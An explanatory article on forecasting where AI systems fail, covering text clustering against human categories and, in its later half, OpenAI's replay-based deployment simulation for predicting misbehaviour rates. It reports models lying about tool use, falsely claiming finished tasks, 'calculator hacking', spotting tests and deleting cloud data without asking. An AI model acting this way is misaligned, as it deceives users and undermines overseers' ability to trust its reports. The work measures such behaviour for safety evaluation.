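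How well clusters match human categories depends on technical choices as well as on the text. These figures come from embeddings that the researchers had first compressed to fewer numbers. Without compression, GPT-2's purity with five clusters was 37.8%, while BERT's was still 85.7%.

### Is the cluster wrong, or the label?

With BERT and five clusters, roughly 1,200 sentences ended up in a cluster where most sentences came from a different source. They averaged 11.6 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 20.5 for the whole collection. Short sentences give an algorithm little information to group them by. For example, "At the end we say good bye" came from the software texts but was grouped with the subtitles. It's hard to call either the cluster or the label wrong, because the label records the sentence's source, which nothing in the sentence reveals.

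The computing cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, 340 of which contained numbers. One, from a medical document, was just "34% 25% 34%". Grouping it with computing is wrong by subject, since the percentages have nothing to do with software. But the grouping might help predict how well a program will translate a sentence, because the program can copy figures unchanged whatever document they come from. Sentences made up mostly of figures could therefore be a sensible category, even if "computing" is a misleading name for it.

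A clustering algorithm grouped a line of film dialogue with legal texts. In the line, a character demands that someone be referred to the International Criminal Court. The cluster reflects the line's subject, or domain, while the human label "film dialogue" reflects its form, or genre. The cluster is a better guide to a translation program's errors if the program lacks legal vocabulary, but the label is better if the program struggles with speech.

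The algorithm put "Automatic Red-Eye Removal", a photo-editing function, in the medical cluster, which is clearly a mistake. But the texts labeled as software also include a warning about lung damage from swallowing a product, and the medical cluster suits that warning better than its label does.

The algorithm placed 372 sentences from other sources in the subtitles cluster. Of these, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% in the whole collection. One was "What is Avonex?" from the medical documents. So the algorithm seems to have formed this cluster largely by conversational style, while the medical and legal clusters follow subject. A person designing categories would probably separate style from subject.

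Aharoni and Goldberg conclude from such cases that clusters define domains better than sources do. That may be true of single sentences, but it doesn't show which grouping better predicts where a system will fail.

### What the source labels say about performance

The same study offers some evidence on that question. The researchers trained a separate German–English translation model on each of the five sources and tested each model on all five. Here are the BLEU scores.

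| Tested on | Medical model | Legal model | Koran model | Software model | Subtitles model | Model trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56.5 | 21.7 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 7.9 | 53.3 |
| Law | 18.3 | 59.0 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 57.2 |
| Koran | 1.9 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 20.9 |
| Software | 11.4 | 13.1 | 0.2 | 43.0 | 8.5 | 42.1 |
| Subtitles | 4.3 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 27.3 | 27.6 |

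The fairest comparison is between models tested on the same text, because BLEU also depends on the text itself. On legal text, the legal model scored 59.0, while the best model trained on another single source scored 18.3. The source labels alone would have been enough to predict a severe drop, even though they look crude compared with the clusters.

The model trained on everything, in the last column, is closer to today's systems, which learn from very mixed text. It was within about three points of the specialist on medical, legal and software text, and better than the specialist on the other two sources. Once a system has been trained on all the sources, a label is no longer a sign that a text is unfamiliar, though it may still indicate that the text is hard.

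Aharoni and Goldberg also compared the BLEU score for each pair of training and test sources with the similarity of the two sources' average embeddings, and found a correlation of 0.81. Five of the 25 pairs match a source with itself, which gives a similarity of 1 and usually a high score, so those pairs probably account for part of the correlation. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the subtitles model scored 6.4 on the Koran while the Koran model scored 0.5 on subtitles. The Koran model had only about 18,000 training examples, compared with 500,000 for the subtitles model, and embedding similarity doesn't measure the amount of training data.

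The researchers also used embeddings to select training text. They gave a classifier 2,000 sentences from one source and used it to select the 500,000 most similar sentences from the whole collection. Models trained on the selected text averaged 41.3, compared with 40.3 for models trained on all the text with the right source label. This advantage was entirely due to the Koran, where correctly labelled text is scarce. On the other four sources, models averaged 46.1 with the classifier's selections and 46.5 with the labelled text. The classifier also relied on the human categories, since its 2,000 examples came from a labelled source.

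### Categories that ordinary embeddings miss

Embeddings tend to place texts on the same topic close together, so clusters recover topical categories more easily than categories of style. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by the content of the problems, such as money, travel times or counting objects. An instruction-following embedding model told to group them by reasoning style produced much the same clusters.

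They then used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, each with a short label written by a language model. They kept the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning" and clustered the solutions by which of those features were present. The new clusters separated solutions that use "first" and "then" to order steps, solutions that use "so" and "since" to give reasons, and bare calculations. On artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style, this filtering also recovered each of the four properties more precisely than the other embeddings did.

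Jiang and colleagues' method finds groups without labelled examples, but a person has to say which property matters. The reasoning clusters were also less distinct than the ordinary ones. When a language model reassigned solutions using only descriptions of the clusters, it got an average of 68% right for the reasoning clusters and 78% for the ordinary ones. The study was about exploring text, so a developer would still have to check whether a model makes more errors in one of these groups.

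Some differences between texts barely affect clusters. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) studied scores that compare two collections of text by how often each cluster occurs. Shuffling the sentences within texts noticeably changed which clusters the texts fell into, but removing every "a" and "the" had little effect on the scores. If a system does badly on messages from people who leave out articles, such clusters could mix those messages with standard ones and hide the problem.

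How well clusters match human categories also depends on how distinct the categories are. In *Computational thematics*, Sobchuk and Šeļa (2023) tried to recover four genres (detective fiction, fantasy, romance and science fiction) from 200 novels. These genres depend on plot and setting, so they are closer to subjects than to genres defined by purpose and form. They tested 291 combinations of text processing, features and distance measures, and the ten best had a median adjusted Rand index of 0.66 to 0.70. None of those ten used the lightest processing, which removed only the 100 most common words. The best one also removed names and replaced rarer words with common synonyms, so the clusters came closest to the human categories after the researchers had removed much of what else makes novels similar.

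### When people disagree about the groups

A low score against one person's categories may not mean that the clusters are bad, because another person might have grouped the same texts differently. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) measured such differences by giving pairs of experts the same 20 statements about Danish policy problems. Each expert arranged the statements on a flat surface, with similar ones close together, and a program turned each arrangement into clusters.

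The two experts' clusters had an average adjusted Rand index of only 0.33, not much above the 0.28 in the earlier example, where a fifth of the texts were out of place. For all 32 embedding models the researchers tested, the clusters matched the experts' clusters less closely than the experts' clusters matched each other, though for some models the difference was not significant.

The researchers also asked which of two statements is closer to a third. For statements about responsible AI, two experts agreed in about 82% of comparisons, while the best model agreed with an expert in about 69%. The paper reports a gap of 27 percentage points because it measures agreement on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for full agreement, which doubles the gap in actual answers.

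The models' errors had a pattern. Experts placed a complaint about central regulation near one about the slow revision of the Budget Law because both concern state limits on local government. The best model placed the first complaint closer to a statement about social inequality. It also grouped statements about deliberate manipulation using AI with statements about historical bias. The two kinds of statement use similar words but call for different responses.

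A program can agree with experts more than they agree with one another, though researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling. This can happen when the program's clusters fall between those of two experts who differ in opposite directions. In a second study, on uses of AI in the US government, the experts' clusters agreed only moderately, and not clearly more than the models' did. Each study had only six experts, whom Rystrøm and colleagues chose because they shared a field, so a more varied group might have agreed even less.

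### Which grouping predicts errors

A forecaster can test a grouping without deciding whether it is natural. She measures the system's accuracy in each group, uses that as the forecast for every new input in the group, and calculates the Brier score. Suppose a model answers 80% of prompts correctly. Forecasting 0.8 for every prompt gives a Brier score of 0.160. If dividing the prompts into two equally sized topics gives accuracies of 82% and 78%, the score falls only to 0.1596. If dividing them into equally sized groups of short and long prompts gives 95% and 65%, it falls to 0.138. Prompt length is then the better grouping for forecasting, even if the topics match human categories perfectly. She has to test on new inputs because splitting groups further never worsens the score on the inputs used to measure accuracy, just as it never lowers purity.

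Topic is often a weak predictor of failure because prompts on one topic can differ greatly in difficulty. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes good romantic stories but fails when the story must also be an adventure. Ordinary embeddings put the two requests close together, so a cluster containing both may make the model look bad at romance in general.

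Their method represents each prompt as a box instead of a point. The position of the box represents the prompt's meaning, and its size represents how general the prompt is. The box for a more specific request should lie inside the box for the general one. The degree to which prompt a implies prompt b is

p(b | a) = volume shared by a and b / volume of a.

In two dimensions, "write a story" might be a 4 × 4 square and "write an adventure story" a 2 × 2 square inside it. Any adventure story is a story, so the score from "write an adventure story" to "write a story" is 4/4 = 1. In the other direction it is 4/16 = 0.25. The cosine between two ordinary embeddings is the same both ways, so it can't show which prompt is more specific. The researchers trained the method on about 200,000 examples, including real prompts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten to be increasingly general.

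Box embeddings were tested on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with scored answers from 17 language models. Each prediction of a model's score on a new prompt was the average of its scores on the five nearest prompts. The root-mean-square error was 1.53 with boxes, 1.61 with ordinary embeddings, and 1.83 for a random baseline. Part of the gap between boxes and ordinary embeddings came from the training data, which included pairs of general and specific prompts that ordinary embeddings can only treat as similar. When ordinary embeddings were trained without those pairs, their error fell to 1.56, about 2% higher than the error with boxes.

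The researchers then built a tree of clusters and counted any cluster with an average score at or below roughly the 25th percentile as a weakness. Boxes gave 7.7% more such clusters than ordinary embeddings. The paper's headline figure of 13.5% adds up the counts for every minimum cluster size, so a weak cluster of ten prompts counts nine times and a weak pair counts once. Neither figure excludes clusters that scored low by chance, as a pair easily can. The two trees also used different rules for merging clusters, so the boxes may not explain the whole difference. Bhuiya and colleagues say they used these counts as proxies because having experts judge the clusters would have been too costly.

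The evidence was clearer that the trees captured how specific a prompt is. When a language model judged which of two similar prompts was more specific, it chose the one deeper in the box tree 68% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary embeddings and 50% for chance. But specificity is only one source of difficulty. A request for the capital of France is easy even though it allows only one right answer.

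In a comparison of a small and a large version of Llama 2, the larger model did better on most kinds of prompts. Both scored poorly on many multilingual prompts, and the larger one failed on some very specific requests in areas where it otherwise did well. Forecasting an upgraded model's performance by raising every cluster's score by the same amount would miss these failures.

Another approach is to adjust the clusters using models' results. Two history questions may have close embeddings even if one asks for the date of a battle and the other asks how many kings on a list ruled for more than ten years. A model that is good at recall will do well on the first, while a model that counts carefully will do well on the second. A program can give each model a strength in each cluster and forecast that model A beats model B with probability a/(a + b), where a and b are their strengths. With strengths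 of 4 and 1, A should win 80% of the time. The program then adjusts the clusters until these forecasts fit the recorded wins.

Clustering prompts by which models win on them groups prompts that demand similar abilities, which should help an operator choose between models. It is less useful for predicting failure, since the winning model's answer may also be wrong. A new prompt also has no recorded wins, so the program still has to assign it to a cluster based on its text.

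### What people conclude from a slice

Someone usually has to turn a cluster into a statement such as "the model misses trains in snow" before acting on it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such statements are true. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then clustered the images with two algorithms, Domino and the newer PlaneSpot, which both take the model's errors into account. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen errors.

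Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and described where the model did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. They could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because the rest had too few matching photographs.

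| Photographs shown | Correct descriptions (%) | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino slices | 73 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Participants found slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and just as many photographs matched their descriptions, but about half the descriptions of PlaneSpot slices were wrong.

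Coherent slices were no more likely than slices overall to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose the model detects 80% of trains in snow, the same as in other weather, and the collection has 200 photographs of trains in snow. The model misses 40 of these trains, and an algorithm could fill a slice with 20 of those errors. The slice would be coherent, but someone looking at it might wrongly conclude that the model does worse in snow.

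People also described the same slice differently. Three participants saw each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the algorithms' slices and all different for 30%. The participants were not experts on the photographs, but disagreement could well be greater in specialist work, because X-rays and legal contracts should be harder to describe than everyday objects.

### Choosing between categories and clusters

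Human categories are easier to use in rules than clusters. A hospital can require a doctor to check every summary for a patient under 16, and staff can follow the rule without running a program. A rule about "cluster 41" would be much harder to justify. A category with a written definition also stays the same when the developer changes the embedding model, so the developer can compare this year's error rate with last year's. However, people may apply the definition inconsistently, and someone has to think of the category and pay for labels.

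Clusters need no category labels and can be much finer than any list of categories people would maintain. They may also reveal groups nobody had thought of, such as sentences made up mostly of numbers. But clusters are unstable. If an operator clusters her traffic again every month, cluster 7 in June may have little in common with cluster 7 in May. She can keep the old cluster centres and assign each new input to the nearest one, but then she will also assign an entirely new kind of request to an existing cluster and use that cluster's forecast for it.

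The most reliable way to forecast is probably to use clusters to suggest categories and then test those categories separately. The developer examines a cluster where the system does poorly, writes a definition that doesn't mention the system's errors, and has someone label a new random sample of inputs that fit the definition. With 100 inputs and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about eight points either way. If the system does no worse on this sample than usual, the definition was wrong, but the cluster may still contain a real weakness that needs a better description.

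## Forecasts made by replaying real conversations and checked after release

A fresh sample of inputs is the best test of a suspected weakness, but an unreleased model has no users to supply one, so the closest substitute is what people sent to its predecessor. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called *deployment simulation*, which replays real conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release.

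### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Let the new model answer the message.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories to track.
4. Have another language model grade every answer for each category, following fixed instructions. The share of answers it flags is the forecast, which the developer can publish before release.
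5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real answers and compare the rates.

For example, suppose a user asked the old model about train times and then asked whether it had checked the operator's website. The old model answered that it hadn't. The new model gets the same conversation without that last answer, and replies that it did check. The grader flags this as lying about tools. If the grader flags 200 out of 100,000 replayed answers as lying about tools, the forecast rate after release is 200 per 100,000 answers.

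Methods such as thresholded confidence infer a model's errors from indirect signs. In a replay, the new model answers messages from real conversations, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume that it behaves like the old one. The forecast still depends on users sending the new model similar messages and on the replay matching the conditions of the live service.

The replay stops after one answer, so it misses how users respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve.

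### What the study covered

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of unwanted behaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking to grade all the answers. Eleven categories concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

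The sample came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, chats by OpenAI's employees, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and from the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. It also excluded every conversation with an attached file. The results therefore provide little evidence about uses such as a law firm uploading contracts.

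The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) accurately calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", but readers could take this to mean that the researchers made all of them before release.

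### Will a problem become more or less common?

Williams and colleagues forecast whether nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with each of three releases. They used both the simulation and OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For the simulation, they replayed the old model's conversations through both the old and the new model and compared how often each produced each kind of content.

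| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The 92% and 54% figures in OpenAI's announcement and in press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* come from the first row. Nine of the 13 large changes were in the retrospective forecasts. A developer can't know before release which changes will be large, and for the smaller ones the simulation was right about as often as a coin toss.

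The two methods gave different results on five of the 13 large changes. Three of these were changes in extremist content. None of the models produced any on the difficult prompts, so that method predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. The simulation was right all three times, but it relied on very few cases. Before the release of GPT-5.1, for example, it found rates of 0.7 per 100,000 conversations for the old model and 1.3 for the new one, which is roughly one case compared with two in simulations of about 200,000 conversations each. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right on nine of the ten large changes and the difficult prompts on seven.

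The simulation did not need difficult prompts for each category, so the researchers could also use it for the other kinds of misbehaviour. It was right about 84% of large changes across all the categories they tracked.

### How common will it be?

A developer also needs to know the rate itself. Williams and colleagues measure errors as ratios, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. The table shows rates for six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

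| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exactly right. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, an error that chance can't explain. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 conversations, and the 95% interval for three cases reaches only about 4.4 per 100,000.

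Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are over 100 times as common as others, and almost any sensible forecast will rank the common ones above the rare ones. In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

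Repeating the old rate takes no effort, so the simulation should have to beat it. The researchers preregistered a test of whether it would. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, using the binomial negative log-likelihood, and averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation scored better in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse.

To test the difference, they assumed that neither method was better, so each category's difference in score was equally likely to favour either one. They then reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. In 65.67% of combinations, the average difference favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did (p = 0.6567). The test therefore did not support the claim that simulation is more accurate than repeating the old rate.

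The result isn't strong evidence against the simulation either, because a few common behaviours dominate the average. The old rate was a much better forecast for fabricated facts, and the simulation was better by almost as much for lying about tools. Calculator hacking had the next largest effect. The result was also sensitive to a data error. The researchers first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a worse forecast than it was. Before they corrected this, p was 0.199.

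The simulation's estimate was closer to the new real rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference comes from how the groups are defined, since the old rate is off by at least 1.5-fold for every category in the first group and by less for every category in the second.

The simulation's forecasts were also more accurate than rates estimated from the difficult prompts, in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but this baseline was weak. For each category, the researchers fitted a line to the results of only three earlier models and used it to convert GPT-5.4's failures on the difficult prompts into a forecast. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the resulting forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The researchers don't treat the comparison as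 confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered before release, p was 0.13.

### Changed inputs or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live service. After release, a developer can separate these causes by replaying the new model's own conversations through it. Let F be the forecast, R the rate in this second replay and T the real rate. Then

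F/T = (F/R) × (R/T).

F/R measures the effect of changed inputs, because F and R come from the same model and the same replay software. R/T measures the effect of the replay environment, because R and T come from the same model and the same inputs. If F is 12, R is 10 and T is 20 per 100,000, the changed inputs raised the forecast by a factor of 1.2 and the replay environment halved it. The errors partly cancel, and the forecast is 0.6 times the real rate.

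For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the replay environment caused most of the error in the categories with the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software behind ChatGPT. This is encouraging because developers control their own software but not what users ask.

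A forecaster can also reduce the effect of an unfaithful replay by comparing two replays. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.2 itself, the rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was about 56. Replaying them through GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, which is far below GPT-5.2's real rate but almost the same as its replayed rate. Multiplying the old real rate by the ratio of the two replays gives a forecast of 56 × 36.5/37.6 = 54, which is much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. This method works only if the replay distorts both models' rates by about the same factor. For sexual content, the same adjustment makes the forecast worse.

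Conversations that involve tools are especially hard to replay faithfully. A model that searches the web in March may not find the same pages its predecessor found in January, and a coding agent may depend on files that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

The researchers tested a workaround on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. Whenever the new model called a tool, another language model simulated the tool's response. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared each replay with the real session and picked which one was real. It mistook the replay for the real session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material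 and 49.5% when it had all of it, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

A stronger judge may notice more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a similar test in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and the replay won 42% of the time.

Small inconsistencies in a replay matter because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. When asked to classify conversations as real use or a test, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of their replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional evaluations. According to a reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors may make models suspicious in both real and replayed conversations. OpenAI warns in a more recent post, *How we measure alignment*, that models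 are getting better at spotting flaws in simulated tool responses, so developers need to keep checking whether replays still predict real behaviour.

### How much the traffic changes

Changed inputs had a small effect in this study but may have a larger one in other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of the same product, and people probably used them in much the same way. The researchers also measured GPT-5.4's real rates only from one to three weeks after its release. Users still discovering what the model could do might have sent it quite different messages a few months later.

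Rates also vary while a model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, weekly rates within each earlier deployment varied more than the rate changed from one model to the next. The changes between models were larger only in the categories with the most variation. OpenAI also adjusted its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation.

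Changes in what users ask for complicate the comparison after release. Suppose the simulation correctly predicts that a new model will be 20% less likely to produce hateful content in the same conversations, but hateful requests double the following month because of an election. The real rate will rise by 60%, so the forecast will look wrong even though it was right about the model. The researchers drew their conversations from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but now think using only the most recent traffic might work better.

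A larger change in what the model can do is a more serious problem. If a new version can send emails on a user's behalf, people will ask it to, but in none of the old conversations will the model have been able to carry out such a request. Reweighting the old conversations or replaying more of them would not help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle such a large change.

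### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so the researchers also tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, the public dataset that EvalTree's developers had clustered to find weaknesses. It contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its collectors gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats.

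Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can therefore give an outsider a rough idea of how common a problem is, but it is a poor guide to whether an update has made the problem better or worse.

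In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give somewhat different figures because they include two more models, o3 and GPT-5. They also add a category for biological risk and leave out the categories for sexual content involving minors and for remarks by the model that it is being tested. The table compares the two analyses.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
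|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| The same, if the grader can't see the model's reasoning | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

"Misaligned behaviour" here means the categories mostly about dishonesty. The last row matters to outsiders because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning. Accuracy fell moderately without it in both analyses, though the drop was not statistically significant in the three-model analysis. Sheahan and Carroll found that removing the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge whether the model knew it was unsure.

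The post also describes WildChat's average error for the three models in the first analysis as within roughly threefold, which is consistent with the more exact figure of 2.44. Individual forecasts can be much further off. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. These categories include lying about tools and promising to work in the background. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure must use a different measure from the averages in the table. Six of their eight categories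 of misaligned behaviour are agentic, and if those six forecasts were each off by a factor of 37 or more, the average for all eight could not be 3.6. A separate statistical test also found a significant difference, so the finding that agentic categories are harder to forecast is more reliable than the size of the gap.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two methods gave almost identical rankings (rank correlation 0.97). But there were no real rates for the other companies' models, so this shows only that the two tests agree. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

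### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can't measure a failure that doesn't occur in the sample. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, we can set this chance to 5%. For 100,000 conversations,

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/100,000.

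A developer who finds no failures in 100,000 replayed conversations can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If her service handles ten million conversations a day, it could still fail in up to about 300 of them. To lower the limit to about 3 in ten million, she would have to replay ten million conversations without a failure.

OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

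The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection limit because a single odd answer may go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in GPT-5.4's 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds this common, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

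They found none, but the guarantee depends on the assumption about the search, and there is little evidence for that assumption. In a retrospective test, the search would have found calculator hacking in the replays of GPT-5.1 before release. Calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the deployments, so it was probably easier to find than most. The later forecast for GPT-5.4 also shows that finding a behaviour once doesn't mean that replays will measure it accurately in the next model.

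Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose 1% of conversations involve deleting files, and a dangerous failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 1,000 that involve deleting files and would probably miss the failure. A sample of 100,000 file-deletion conversations would contain about ten failures, and multiplying the measured rate by 1% would give the overall rate of one in a million. The developer has to know which conversations to oversample, perhaps by looking at clusters of traffic or past incidents, and will still miss failures that occur elsewhere.

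### Who checks the forecasts

OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the replays and measured the real rates with its own graders. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it adds 10 cases per 100,000 to both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two may agree closely even if most of the flagged answers are harmless. Five of the 20 categories had measured rates below 10 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The study therefore tests how well replays predict what the graders will flag, but not whether the graders are accurate.

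Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but they acknowledge the graders may be imperfect. For misaligned behaviour, the graders also read the model's reasoning, which helps only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI reports that this kind of monitoring works less well on GPT-6 Astra, a later model, than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has published forecasts for later models but has found it harder to check them after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts for that model and warns that some estimates have significant biases. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, OpenAI said that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates because it had changed the simulation too much. The harassment forecast was about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but when OpenAI replayed the same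 conversations through both models, it found no significant change in harassment. Most of the difference between the two forecasts therefore probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate.

The newer simulation seems more faithful. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and about 40% fewer harmful responses about mental health. It tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so one of these changes may be due to chance. The replays also forecast no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. Replays of GPT-5.4 had contained very little of it too, so this forecast in particular needs checking against real use.

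OpenAI could check a forecast for coding agents sooner because its employees use new models before the public does. The replays indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real sessions showed increases of similar size. Again, only OpenAI made the measurements, and some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on the old model's traffic.

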